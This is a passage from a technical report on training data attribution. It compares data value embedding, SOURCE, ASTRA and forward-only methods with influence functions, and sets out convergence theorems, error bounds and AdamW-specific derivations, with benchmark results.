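This is one term of the sum for r_T, so adding the embeddings for all of an example's uses gives its approximate response. Substituting the outer products into P_t yields a recurrence that runs backwards from the last step:

e_{t,k} = (η_t / B) [ ∇ℓ_k(θ_t) − Σ_{s>t} Σ_{i in batch s} (∇ℓ_i(θ_s) · ∇ℓ_k(θ_t)) e_{s,i} ]

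Later examples with similar gradients reduce the effect of an earlier one. For instance, a document about quantum computing has less effect on the final model if many similar documents follow it than if it is one of only a few on the subject.

Comparing every example with every later one would take too long, so the program keeps a running matrix M, which equals I − P_t. It starts with M = 0 at the last step and does two things at each step as it works backwards:

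1. For each example in the batch, it computes e_{t,k} = (η_t / B) (∇ℓ_k(θ_t) − M ∇ℓ_k(θ_t)).
2. It adds e_{t,i} ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)ᵀ to M for every example i in the batch.

This backward pass builds up the product of step matrices first and takes the dot product with ∇m at the end, whereas the one in the previous section starts from the gradient of a particular measurement. The stored embeddings therefore work for any number of measurements, including ones chosen later, and each new prediction requires only ∇m(θ_T) · e_{t,k}.

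M has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so the researchers compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products, and keep a separate M for each layer. They tried this on Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, after training it on 1 per cent of the Pile, a large text collection. The embeddings took 171 GB of disk space. The program processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. Much of the speedup comes from saving compressed gradients during training, whereas LoGRA recomputes every example's gradient on the final model.

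In replayed runs of a small digit classifier, the method's predictions correlated strongly with the true effects of removing an example, whether from only the last epoch or from all epochs. Influence functions, which cannot distinguish between the two removals, correlated very weakly with the true effects in both cases.

On the language model, the average predicted effect of a batch, divided by its learning rate, was briefly high at the start, stayed low for a long stretch and then rose gradually towards the end. The rise fits the fixed-curvature formula, in which later steps reduce the effects of earlier ones. The researchers attribute the early peak to very large gradients at the start of training. They then trained the model using a method of choosing batches that takes more compute, but only for the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. This worked nearly as well as using the method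 throughout, which supports the overall pattern but does not test the predictions for individual examples.

Data value embedding keeps the order of the data but loses some of the curvature. Its outer products can't represent negative curvature, which makes later training enlarge a displacement. Using a separate matrix for each layer ignores interactions between layers, and the projection discards part of each gradient. The formula is for SGD, and the researchers use it as an approximation when the model was trained with Adam.

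The outer products can also have the wrong size. They are meant to approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the Hessian with the network's outputs treated as linear in its parameters. For common classification losses, this matrix equals the average outer product of gradients computed with labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the actual labels. For squared error, the outer product grows with the error, while the true curvature doesn't. In the four-point example, with no projection, the method would estimate the curvature as about 3 instead of 1 and predict a change of −0.34 instead of −0.75. The approximation is therefore better suited to a language model with well-calibrated predictions than to a regression with large errors.

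### SOURCE divides training into segments

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides training into a few segments instead of following individual steps. It assumes that within each segment the Hessian and the example's gradient vary randomly around constant averages.

Take a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g for the removed example. A batch contains the example B/N times on average, so its average direct effect per step is (η/B) × (B/N) × g = (η/N) g. The program then applies the same update K times:

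r ← (I − ηH) r + (η/N) g

If the response is r_start at the beginning of the segment, at the end it is

r_end = (I − ηH)^K r_start + (η/N) [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)^{K−1}] g

As in the fixed-curvature formula, the sum in brackets is a geometric series, here equal to [I − (I − ηH)^K] (ηH)⁻¹. When the learning rate times the curvature is small in every direction, (I − ηH)^K is close to the matrix exponential exp(−ηKH). Substituting it gives the two factors that SOURCE uses:

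r_end = exp(−ηKH) r_start + (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

The factor exp(−ηKH) determines how much of an earlier effect remains after the segment, and (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ determines how much the segment adds. In a direction with curvature h, these factors become e^{−ηKh} and (1 − e^{−ηKh})/h. The second has a finite limit in a flat direction (h = 0), even though a flat direction makes H non-invertible.

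The two factors make it possible to treat the stages of training separately. The table gives them for two 100-step segments with the same curvature and a learning rate of 0.1. The last column, in units of g/N, is for an example that appears only in the first segment.

| Curvature h | Effect added in the first segment | Share that survives the second | Effect after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
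| 0.1 | 6.32 | 0.37 | 2.33 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 0.90 | 8.61 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 0.99 | 9.85 |

With a single segment, r_start is zero and only the second factor remains. SOURCE then resembles the damped influence function described earlier, with λ = 1/(ηK), except that it uses averages over training instead of the final Hessian and gradient. Bae and colleagues trained one clothing classifier for 20 epochs and another for three epochs on partly mislabelled pictures. With each run divided into three segments and momentum taken into account, λ is 0.005 for the 20-epoch run and 0.10 for the three-epoch run.

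To apply the factors to real networks, SOURCE uses an approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and describes each one with two much smaller matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It provides approximate eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so the program can apply each factor to one eigenvalue at a time. In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with EK-FAC. Averaging the parameters within each segment beforehand reduces that to three times.

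### How accurate SOURCE was

Bae and colleagues measured accuracy with the linear datamodelling score (LDS). They trained models on 100 random halves of the data, with several fresh runs for each half, and compared the average results with the predictions. These are the scores for the clothing classifier after 20 epochs, using predictions from one original model or averaged over ten:

| Method | One model | Ten models |
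|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, without curvature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn, six checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

HYDRA did no better than TracIn, even though it uses gradients from every step and TracIn uses them from only six checkpoints. Averaging over ten models barely improved either method, which suggests that most of their error is systematic rather than noise from a particular run. The influence function gained much more from averaging.

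The other experiments included models as large as GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million parameters. With ten models, SOURCE had the highest score on every task except classifying small photographs with ResNet-9, a convolutional network.

To test unconverged models, the researchers corrupted 30 per cent of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. TracIn outperformed the influence function, as expected for a short run, and SOURCE outperformed both. SOURCE's advantage over the influence function also appeared in linear models after three epochs and shrank with further training. Since linear models have a convex loss, this supports the explanation that the influence function fails because training stops early.

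In the first two-stage experiment, a network trained for 20 epochs on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 or 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The task was to predict how removing first-stage digits would change the final model's behaviour on test digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the second experiment, ResNet-50, a larger image network, trained on photos, cartoons and sketches, then on paintings. SOURCE used one segment for each stage, while the influence function had to treat both stages as a single dataset. In these experiments and those with unconverged networks, SOURCE with one model usually scored higher than the other methods with ten.

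The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of dividing training into segments. The influence function used a damping of 0.00000001, which barely limits its estimates in flat directions, whereas SOURCE limits them automatically. Part of SOURCE's lead may therefore come from better damping. The two-stage results are stronger evidence for segments, because an influence function cannot account for which stage an example belonged to, whatever its damping.

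SOURCE ignores when an example is used within a segment. In the earlier 100-step run, with a curvature of 1, an example used at the last step had a multiplier of 0.1, and one used at the first step had almost no effect. With the whole run as one segment, SOURCE gives both the average, about 0.01. The averaging matters little if an example returns in every epoch, but much more if it appears only once. SOURCE also ignores negative curvature and correlations between steps. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change too much during pretraining for the averages to be reasonable. The method then needs more segments and more computation.

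### ASTRA improves the curvature calculation

Using more computation in EK-FAC does not eliminate its errors. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reduce these errors with ASTRA, a method that starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it.

Suppose the program needs x = (H + λI)⁻¹ b for some vector b. Writing A for the EK-FAC approximation of H, ASTRA repeats the update

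x ← x + α (A + λI)⁻¹ [b − (H + λI) x]

where α is a step size. The expression in square brackets is the remaining error, which the program estimates from a random batch using Gauss-Newton-vector products. Starting from x = 0 with α = 1, the first update gives EK-FAC's own answer. If A were exact, the calculation would be finished at that point.

Koh and Liang used a similar iteration without the approximate curvature A. It can take thousands of updates because it moves slowly in flat directions. Dividing by A makes progress more even across directions, and Wang and colleagues used only 200 to 300 updates. Wang and colleagues need a separate calculation for each measurement and, with SOURCE, for each segment too.

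The ASTRA paper combines ASTRA with SOURCE by replacing (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ with the damped inverse (H + I/(ηK))⁻¹. This makes the curvature more accurate but the formula less accurate, because the damped inverse is somewhat too small at moderate curvatures. The other factor, exp(−ηKH), still comes from EK-FAC because the paper found no evidence that improving it would help.

ASTRA raised the LDS in almost every experiment, for both influence functions and SOURCE. Influence functions with ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings with one model, and averaging over several models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on photographs, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, for example that gradients at different positions in the image are uncorrelated, so ASTRA had more error to correct. Wang and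 colleagues used the damping implied by SOURCE for both versions of the influence function, which makes this a fairer test of the curvature calculation than a comparison with an undamped influence function.

To test which directions matter, they also discarded the flatter ones from the influence-function estimates for two small image classifiers, and the scores dropped considerably. Any method that keeps only the steepest directions to save space may have the same problem. The result also helps explain why stopping the iteration early is harmful. Stopping after J updates without A has roughly the same effect as adding extra damping of 1/(αJ), and damping affects flat directions most.

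ASTRA improves the curvature estimate but still uses one average Hessian and one average gradient per segment, so it loses the same timing information as SOURCE. Its version of the influence function uses no information from before the end of training.

### A forward calculation from the trained model

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, also carry a displacement forward, but they start from the final parameters after training. They run gradient descent twice on the whole training loss, once with example k's weight slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered. The difference between the two resulting sets of parameters follows nearly the same recursion as the response, except that every step matrix contains the Hessian at the end of training. To predict the effect on a measurement, they evaluate it with both sets of parameters and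 divide the change in its value by the difference in weight. This needs no gradient of the measurement, which is convenient for a system that answers many queries.

Accuracy rose steeply over roughly the first 200 steps and then levelled off. On a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters, the method achieved an LDS of 0.49, comparable to the best existing methods in the same benchmark. Its correlation with the effects of removing single examples was only 0.022. Ma and Nyarko report this as the highest among the methods compared, but it is too low to be useful for predicting the effect of one example. These scores compare predictions with retrained models and do not separate the error of the short calculation from the noise of retraining or the loss of the original training path.

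With enough steps, the calculation approaches the damped influence function, so it no longer reflects the data order, the learning-rate schedule or anything else about the original run. It also requires separate gradient-descent runs for each training example and two evaluations for every pair of training example and query. Searching a million examples for the causes of one answer would take two million evaluations. The method is more practical for a few large sources, such as a publisher whose documents the program can up-weight and down-weight together.

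## What the response becomes after long training

When the curvature and gradient are fixed, the response approaches the influence function as training continues. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a similar result for SGD on losses that may have many minima and flat directions, as neural network losses do. The conditions of their theorem help show when the influence function can replace the unrolled calculation.

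### The average update and its fixed point

Given the learning rate, the next pair (θ_{t+1}, r_{t+1}) depends only on the current pair and the new batch. If the program draws every batch independently, the pairs form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends on its present state but not on earlier ones. The response alone isn't a Markov chain, because its update uses H_t and g_t, which depend on θ_t. Mathematicians have well-studied tools for finding the long-run behaviour of Markov chains.

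Most training programs instead shuffle the data and use every example once before repeating any. Their batches aren't independent, because an example that has already appeared can't appear again until the next epoch. The theorem doesn't cover this case.

To find where the chain is heading, suppose the parameters have settled at a minimum θ*. Write H for the Hessian of the average training loss there and g for example k's gradient. Averaged over the batches, the update is then the one that SOURCE repeats within a segment:

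r ← (I − ηH) r + (η/N) g

This update leaves r unchanged when Hr = g/N. If H has an inverse, the solution is r = (1/N) H⁻¹ g, which is the influence function. The learning rate cancels out, so it affects how quickly r converges but not the value it converges to. Momentum doesn't change that value either. In the four-point example, H = 1, g = 1 − 4 = −3 and N = 4, so r = −0.75, as before.

With random batches and a constant learning rate, the response keeps fluctuating. If the program draws one of the four points at random at each step, the response still averages −0.75 in the long run, but its standard deviation is 0.73 at a learning rate of 0.5 and 0.08 at a rate of 0.01. The response at a single step can therefore be far from the influence function even when the average agrees with it. The response itself converges only if the learning rate falls during training.

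### A discrepancy of a factor of N

Mlodozeniec and colleagues mix two scalings in their printed equations. They define the influence function as H⁻¹g, without the 1/N, which is right if the loss is L − εℓ_k and ε = 1/N removes the example. But their SGD update multiplies the example's gradient by 1 − ε, so ε = 1 removes the example and the response is N times smaller. Their recursion therefore tends to H⁻¹g/N, not the H⁻¹g given in their theorem.

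In the four-point example, the recursion tends to −0.75, but the theorem's formula gives −3. The algorithm multiplies the unrolled response by 1/N to predict the effect of removal, which would turn −0.75 into −0.19. All the equations agree if the update uses 1 − Nε instead of 1 − ε. They also agree if the update stays the same, the theorem gains a factor of 1/N, as below, and the algorithm no longer divides by N.

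The slip doesn't affect the convergence argument, because multiplying r by a constant doesn't change whether it converges. One lemma in the proof also has a stray minus sign in front of the influence function, which contradicts the equation the lemma starts from.

### The convergence theorem

H has no inverse at a minimum with flat directions, so the theorem uses the pseudoinverse H⁺. It divides by the curvature in curved directions and gives zero in flat ones.

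Suppose SGD, with independently drawn batches, converges to the set of local minima, and the conditions listed below hold. Then, in this report's scaling, Theorem 2 states that with probability 1 the pair (θ_t, r_t) approaches the set of pairs

(θ*, (1/N) H⁺ g + v), with Hv = 0

where θ* is a local minimum, and H and g are the Hessian and the example's gradient at θ*. The vector v is the part of the response that lies in flat directions. The theorem doesn't determine v, which can depend on the whole history of the run and may never settle.

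Convexity is not among the conditions. The classical derivation doesn't strictly need it either: at an isolated local minimum with an invertible Hessian, the influence function correctly gives the rate at which that minimum moves as an example loses weight. The theorem goes further by allowing minima that form a connected valley and by linking the formula to the path SGD takes. It has six assumptions:

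- **Smoothness.** The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and don't change abruptly as the parameters move. This excludes ReLU networks, because their gradients can jump.
- **A falling learning rate.** The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets training travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the batch noise die out. A rate proportional to 1/t qualifies. A constant rate does not, and neither does 1/√t, which falls too slowly.
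- **Boundedness.** The parameters and the response never run off to infinity. Logistic regression without weight decay violates this if a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, since its parameters then grow forever. The paper proves that the response stays bounded for an idealised, noise-free version of training but assumes it for SGD.
- **No slope along flat directions.** At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a direction where the average loss has zero curvature. If two examples pulled equally hard in opposite directions along a flat valley, removing one would let the other pull without resistance, and the response would grow without limit.
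- **A gap above zero curvature.** Across all the minima, curvatures can be exactly zero, but the positive ones can't be arbitrarily small. Otherwise H⁺ could become arbitrarily large.
- **Sufficiently fast convergence.** Near the minima, the idealised version of training converges at a guaranteed rate, and its distance from the end point, added up over time, is finite. The loss θ⁴ fails this test because its bottom is so flat that training slows to a crawl.

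The assumption about slopes is less demanding than it looks, because many flat directions come from symmetries of the network. In a classifier that uses softmax to turn outputs into probabilities, adding the same number to every output bias changes no prediction, so no example's loss has a slope in that direction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard fast convergence as the most significant assumption, but they consider it much weaker than the strong convexity that people usually cite as a requirement for influence functions.

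### Why the response converges

The proof replaces SGD with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters then move continuously, and a step with learning rate η corresponds to an amount η of training time. In place of the two update rules there are two differential equations:

dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ)

dr/dτ = −H(θ) r + g(θ)/N

where τ is training time, the sum of the learning rates so far. As θ approaches θ*, H(θ) and g(θ) approach their values at the minimum. Let x be the gap between the response and its predicted limit, r − (1/N) H⁺g, and consider it separately in curved and flat directions.

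In curved directions, the first term in the equation for r would, on its own, shrink the gap x at least as fast as e^{−λτ}, where λ is the smallest positive curvature at θ*. Changes in H and g keep disturbing the gap, but these disturbances fade as θ settles, so the gap closes. In flat directions nothing shrinks the response, so whatever it accumulated there earlier in training remains. That accumulated total is finite because θ converges quickly.

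The last part of the argument extends the result from gradient flow to SGD. Each SGD step equals a gradient-flow step plus an error, most of which comes from using a batch instead of all the data. This batch noise averages to zero, so when the learning rates are small enough, the noise accumulated over any fixed stretch of training time is negligible. Late in training, SGD therefore follows gradient flow closely for long enough for the response to get near its limit.

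The amount of training this requires depends heavily on the learning rate schedule. With rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, halving the gap along a single direction of fixed curvature takes about 530 steps if the curvature is 0.1, but more than 10^300 steps if it is 0.001. With a rate of 1/t^0.6 at step t, which also meets the conditions, halving the gap at a curvature of 0.001 takes about 1.3 million steps. The theorem guarantees convergence under both schedules, but no real run would be long enough to show it under 1/t at that curvature.

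### Saddle points and flat directions

The standard result for SGD guarantees only that the parameters converge to points where the gradient is zero. These include saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue informally that the response diverges if training converges to a saddle point, since an arbitrarily small change in the loss could push the parameters away from it.

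Under the fixed-curvature formula, with a curvature of −0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the response grows from 10.5 times g/N after 100 steps to about 2.2 million times g/N after 10,000. A run that passes near a saddle and then leaves it has a finite response, but that response can be very large. The researchers note that this might be a limitation of the usual notion of response itself. An example can have a real effect on which side of a saddle a run takes, but a straight-line prediction describes that effect badly.

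For generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, the flat component v is always zero. The paper states this without proof, but it follows from the form of the loss. Each example's loss depends on the parameters only through the dot product θ · x_i, where x_i is the example's input vector, so the gradient of that loss is a multiple of x_i. The Hessian is a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. If all the weights are positive, as in linear and logistic regression, a direction is flat only if it is perpendicular to every x_i. The response starts at zero, and each update adds only multiples of the x_i, so it never gains a component in a flat direction. When such a model satisfies the theorem's conditions, its response converges to exactly (1/N) H⁺g.

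Neural networks have no such guarantee, because the directions of their gradients change during training. An early update can move the parameters in a direction where the loss is curved at the time but flat by the end of training. Later training then cannot undo the displacement.

### The test on concrete data

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a smaller version of their concrete network, so they could invert its Hessian. It had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 4,800 parameters. The training was otherwise the same, with a learning rate that rose to 0.03 over the first 58 of the 580 steps. At different points in training, they predicted how removing data would change the network's output on 103 test points, once with exact unrolled differentiation and once with the influence function.

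The correlation between the two sets of predictions rose during training and reached about 90 per cent. It was higher for smaller learning rates, as expected if SGD has to stay close to gradient flow.

They also checked how much the flat directions mattered, treating a direction as flat if its curvature was less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. Only a tiny part of the measurement's gradient lay in these directions, and removing the flat component from the response barely changed the correlation with the influence function. So although v may depend on the whole training history, it had little effect on the outputs they measured.

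The high correlation is encouraging because the run did not meet the theorem's conditions. It used momentum and gradient clipping, and the paper describes no decay in the learning rate after the warm-up. Momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of each step by about ten, so the training time was at most about 165. The response should therefore have settled only in directions with curvature well above 1/165, or about 0.006. The high correlation suggests that flatter directions contributed little to these predictions.

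However, predictions that were N times too large would have the same correlation, so the test can't detect the factor-of-N error. The test also compares one estimate with another, and both could be wrong about the effect of removing the data. The network is also tiny, and larger ones may have more directions that are nearly flat but still affect the output.

### What carries over to large models

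Training of large models usually ends far from the theorem's limit. Developers usually fix the number of steps in advance and often lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end. The total training time is then finite, and in nearly flat directions the response stops changing before it reaches its limit. Lowering the rate stops the parameters from moving, which can look like convergence, but it doesn't bring them to a minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the final Hessian may even have negative eigenvalues.

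A theorem about infinitely long training also assumes that training keeps returning to each example, which doesn't happen for most documents in language-model pretraining. If an example appears only once, enough further training near a minimum shrinks its response to zero in every curved direction. The influence function H⁺g/N does not shrink to zero, because it assumes the example still makes up its share of the data. For a document seen once, early in a long run, the exact response can therefore move away from the influence function as training continues.

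If a model fits its training data so well that each example's gradient is zero at the end of training, the influence function is zero for every example, and any remaining response must lie in directions in which the loss is flat. Removing an example could still make a large difference. Take a model with one parameter, the loss ½(θ − 4)² on its only data point, a learning rate of 0.5 and a start at zero. The response is −2 after one step and −0.04 after ten. It tends to zero because training eventually brings θ to 4 even if the point is heavily down-weighted. Without the point, θ would stay at 0, so the true effect of removal tends to −4, while the derivative and the influence function both give zero in the limit.

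The influence function also leaves out much of what determines the flat component. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper that introduced SOURCE, lists three omissions: underspecification (many parameter settings fit the data equally well), the optimiser's preference for some of these settings, and training in several stages. Leaving v undetermined is harmless only if the measurement barely changes in flat directions.

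For learning rates that don't fall to zero, Mlodozeniec and colleagues give another argument, which doesn't follow the training path. They treat the final parameters as random, with probability proportional to e^{−βL(θ)}. This is the long-run distribution of Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent that resembles SGD. A larger β means less noise. Reducing an example's weight changes L slightly, which changes the distribution. They prove that as β goes to infinity, if the change in weight is small enough, shifting each model by its influence function turns the old distribution into the new one at least as accurately as any other smooth shift. They judge accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

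This gives the influence function a second justification without convexity, but it again depends on the noise vanishing. It also assumes the parameters have reached the global minima and that the removed example has the same loss at all of them. If its loss differed between minima, removing it would make some minima more likely than others, and shifting each model slightly could not reproduce that change.

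*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates influence without inverting the Hessian. It samples parameter settings using noisy gradient steps and computes statistics of the loss over the samples. This avoids dividing by curvatures near zero and scales to models with billions of parameters. However, the method describes the loss surface that the sampler explores, so it can't recover when an example appeared or how the learning rate changed during training.

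## How well the derivative predicts the same run without the example

The most direct test of the response is to replay the run without the example. If a program computes r_T exactly, the prediction θ_T + r_T can differ from the replayed run's final parameters only through first-order error and rounding. The size of the first-order error depends mostly on how later training changes a small difference between two runs.

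### Two sources of first-order error

Let d_t = θ_t(1) − θ_t be the true difference between the replayed run and the original after t steps. Subtracting the original update from the replayed one gives

d_{t+1} = d_t − η_t [G_t(θ_t + d_t) − G_t(θ_t)] + (η_t / B) δ_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t + d_t)

where G_t is the gradient of the full batch, including example k. The change in gradient in square brackets is exactly H̄_t d_t, where H̄_t is the average of the batch Hessian along the straight line from θ_t to θ_t + d_t. The recursion for the true difference is therefore

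d_{t+1} = (I − η_t H̄_t) d_t + (η_t / B) δ_t ∇ℓ_k(θ_t + d_t)

The response follows a recursion of the same form, but with the Hessian and the example's gradient both taken at θ_t. Subtracting it gives a recursion for the error e_t = d_t − r_t:

e_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) e_t − η_t (H̄_t − H_t) d_t + (η_t / B) δ_t [∇ℓ_k(θ_t + d_t) − g_t]

The step matrix passes on the error that already exists, and new error enters in two ways:

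- The curvature changes along the altered path, so H̄_t differs from H_t. This can add error at every step after the example's first use. If the loss is quadratic, the curvature is the same everywhere and this error is zero.
- The response uses the removed example's gradient at the original parameters, but the replayed run leaves out the gradient at its own parameters. This adds error only when an example returns. At its first use the two runs are still identical.

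The four-point example has a quadratic loss, so its only error comes from the removed gradient. At each step, the step matrix halves the existing error, and the removed gradient adds 0.125 d_t. The true differences after the three steps are −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, so the errors are 0, −0.0625 and −0.125. The last error is the gap found earlier between the true change of −0.875 and the predicted −0.75.

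This error is usually smaller than it is with four points. With N points of equal curvature and long training, the true effect of removing one is g/(N − 1) and the derivative gives g/N, so the prediction falls short by a fraction 1/N of the true effect. That is a quarter for four points and 0.002 per cent for 50,000. The first-order approximation therefore has almost no error when a single example is removed from a large dataset and the model is convex and well-behaved. The error can be much larger for a neural network, because training may enlarge the difference between the two runs.

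### How training amplifies a small difference

With a learning rate η of 0.1, a small difference in a direction of curvature −1 grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, so after 100 steps it is about 13,800 times as large. Differences also grow in directions where the curvature is above 2/η, which is 20 here.

The response includes this growth, so amplification alone doesn't make the prediction wrong. But the error from changing curvature is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so if the difference becomes 100 times larger, this error becomes about 10,000 times larger.

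Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the average loss ¼(θ² − 1)². The loss has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1 and a local maximum at θ = 0, where the curvature is −1. Training uses example k once, in a step that leaves θ at 0.0001 but would have left it at −0.0001 without the example. Training then continues on the average loss with a learning rate of 0.1.

Sixty steps later, the true difference between the runs is −0.0609 and the response is −0.0608. After 200 steps, the original run has settled at 1 and the replayed run at −1, so the true difference is −2. The response is now almost zero, because the upward curvature near θ = 1 has shrunk it again. That is correct for a very slight down-weighting, since that run would also end at 1, but removing the example completely sends the run into the other valley.

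Real networks have far more directions than this example, and a run that crosses a ridge in one of them may still make similar predictions. The example shows only that a perfectly computed derivative can miss a large effect, and that we can't detect the error from the derivative's final value.

### What the proven bounds guarantee

Hara and colleagues proved two bounds on the error, both for training that uses each example once. The bounds cover the error from changing curvature but not the error from the removed gradient, because that error first appears when training uses an example a second time.

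Their bound for convex losses assumes that every example's curvature lies between two positive numbers, h_min and h_max, and that the learning rate is at most 1/h_max. With a constant learning rate and n steps left after the example's use, define

S(h) = (η / B) (1 − ηh)^n ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of the example's gradient. The true effect and the estimate both have lengths between S(h_max) and S(h_min). By the theorem, the distance between them is at most √(2 S(h_min)² + 2 S(h_max)²).

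This error bound is always at least √2 times the largest effect the assumptions allow. With η = 0.1, n = 100 and curvatures between 0.01 and 1, the effect is at most 0.90 in units of (η/B)‖g‖, while the bound on the error is 1.28. Predicting that removal changes nothing would have a better guarantee, since its error would be at most 0.90. The bound shrinks as training continues, but only because the effect of using the example once shrinks too.

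The proof also has a gap. It expands the squared distance between the two vectors, which includes −2 times their dot product, and replaces that term with 2 S(h_max)². The vectors' lengths don't justify this, because both vectors could have length S(h_min) and point in opposite directions. The triangle inequality instead bounds the distance by 2 S(h_min). This is at most √2 times the published bound, so the correction slightly weakens a bound that was already weak.

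For non-convex losses, Hara and colleagues assume a learning rate of about γ/√T, gradients no longer than G and a Hessian that changes at a rate of at most L. Their bound is

exp(O(γ h_max √T)) γ² T G² L / h_max

The bound grows exponentially because it allows the curvature to be −h_max in the worst direction at every step. The theorem states only an upper limit on curvature, but the proof needs this lower limit as well. If γ h_max = 1, the growth factor for 100 steps is again 1.1^100, or about 13,800. For 10,000 steps it is 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43. The bound does not shrink with a larger batch, even though a larger batch gives each example less weight. It shows that the error is finite and that smoother Hessians help, but it is far too large for judging whether a prediction is usable.

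### Early measurements on small models

Hara and colleagues also tested the estimates directly by replaying training with one example left out at a time and comparing the true and predicted changes in validation loss. They did this on three datasets, using 100 random selections of 200 training examples. The networks had two layers of eight ReLU units and trained for only 100 updates.

The reported measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of examples that a method puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

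| Dataset | Logistic regression | Small network | Influence function, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two topics) | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (digits 1 and 7) | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A tau of 0.45 corresponds to 72.5 per cent of pairs in the right order. On the newsgroup posts, about eight of the 20 examples that the method selected were among the network's 20 most influential.

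The results for logistic regression are much better than the convex bound would suggest, so the bound is loose. For the networks, unrolled differentiation did better than the influence function on every dataset, but it made many mistakes even in very short runs. The corners in ReLU may have contributed to these mistakes. Curvature in the loss itself did not, because the researchers calculated the true change in loss by multiplying the true parameter difference by the gradient of the loss.

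### Differentiating the optimiser that trained the model

These tests used plain SGD, but developers train most language models with AdamW. Deng and colleagues measured how much the choice of optimizer matters. Their target, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, is the change in a validation loss from leaving the example out of only one update. Because the example is left out only once, their scores don't measure the error caused by interaction between repeated removals.

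Deng and colleagues divide the possible errors into three types. Configuration errors occur when the formula doesn't match the training procedure, for example in its optimiser, batches or learning-rate schedule. Algorithmic errors come from approximations, such as treating the effect as linear in ε. System errors, which also affect retraining, come from rounding and from graphics processors that don't always give exactly the same result for the same calculation. They found system errors to be relatively small.

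AdamW keeps a running average M of the gradients and a running average V of their squares, and divides one by the square root of the other:

M_t = β₁ M_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) G_t

V_t = β₂ V_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) G_t²

θ_{t+1} = (1 − η_t λ) θ_t − η_t M̂_t / (√V̂_t + ν)

Here λ is the weight decay and ν is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The hats mark the two averages after dividing them by 1 − β₁^{t+1} and 1 − β₂^{t+1}, respectively, to correct for starting them at zero. Every operation acts on each parameter separately.

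Let a_t and b_t be the derivatives of M_t and V_t with respect to the removal weight. The batch gradient changes at the rate G′_t = H_t r_t − (δ_t / B) g_t, as with momentum. Differentiating the three lines gives

a_t = β₁ a_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) G′_t

b_t = β₂ b_{t−1} + 2 (1 − β₂) G_t G′_t

r_{t+1} = (1 − η_t λ) r_t − η_t [ â_t / (√V̂_t + ν) − M̂_t b̂_t / (2 √V̂_t (√V̂_t + ν)²) ]

For Deng and colleagues' target, δ_t is 1 at the chosen update and 0 at all others. The term with b̂_t is specific to Adam-type optimisers. Removing an example changes the estimated size of the gradients, which changes how far every later step moves. A formula that assumes SGD omits this effect, along with the momentum and the separate scaling of each parameter.

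AdamW-influence uses a backward pass like the one for data value embedding. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and true effects for models trained with AdamW. The true effects come from replaying training without one example at a time, for 200 randomly chosen examples for the digit networks and 50 for the language models.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW formula | SGD formula |
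|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected digit network | 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional digit network | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 on encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
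| | 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

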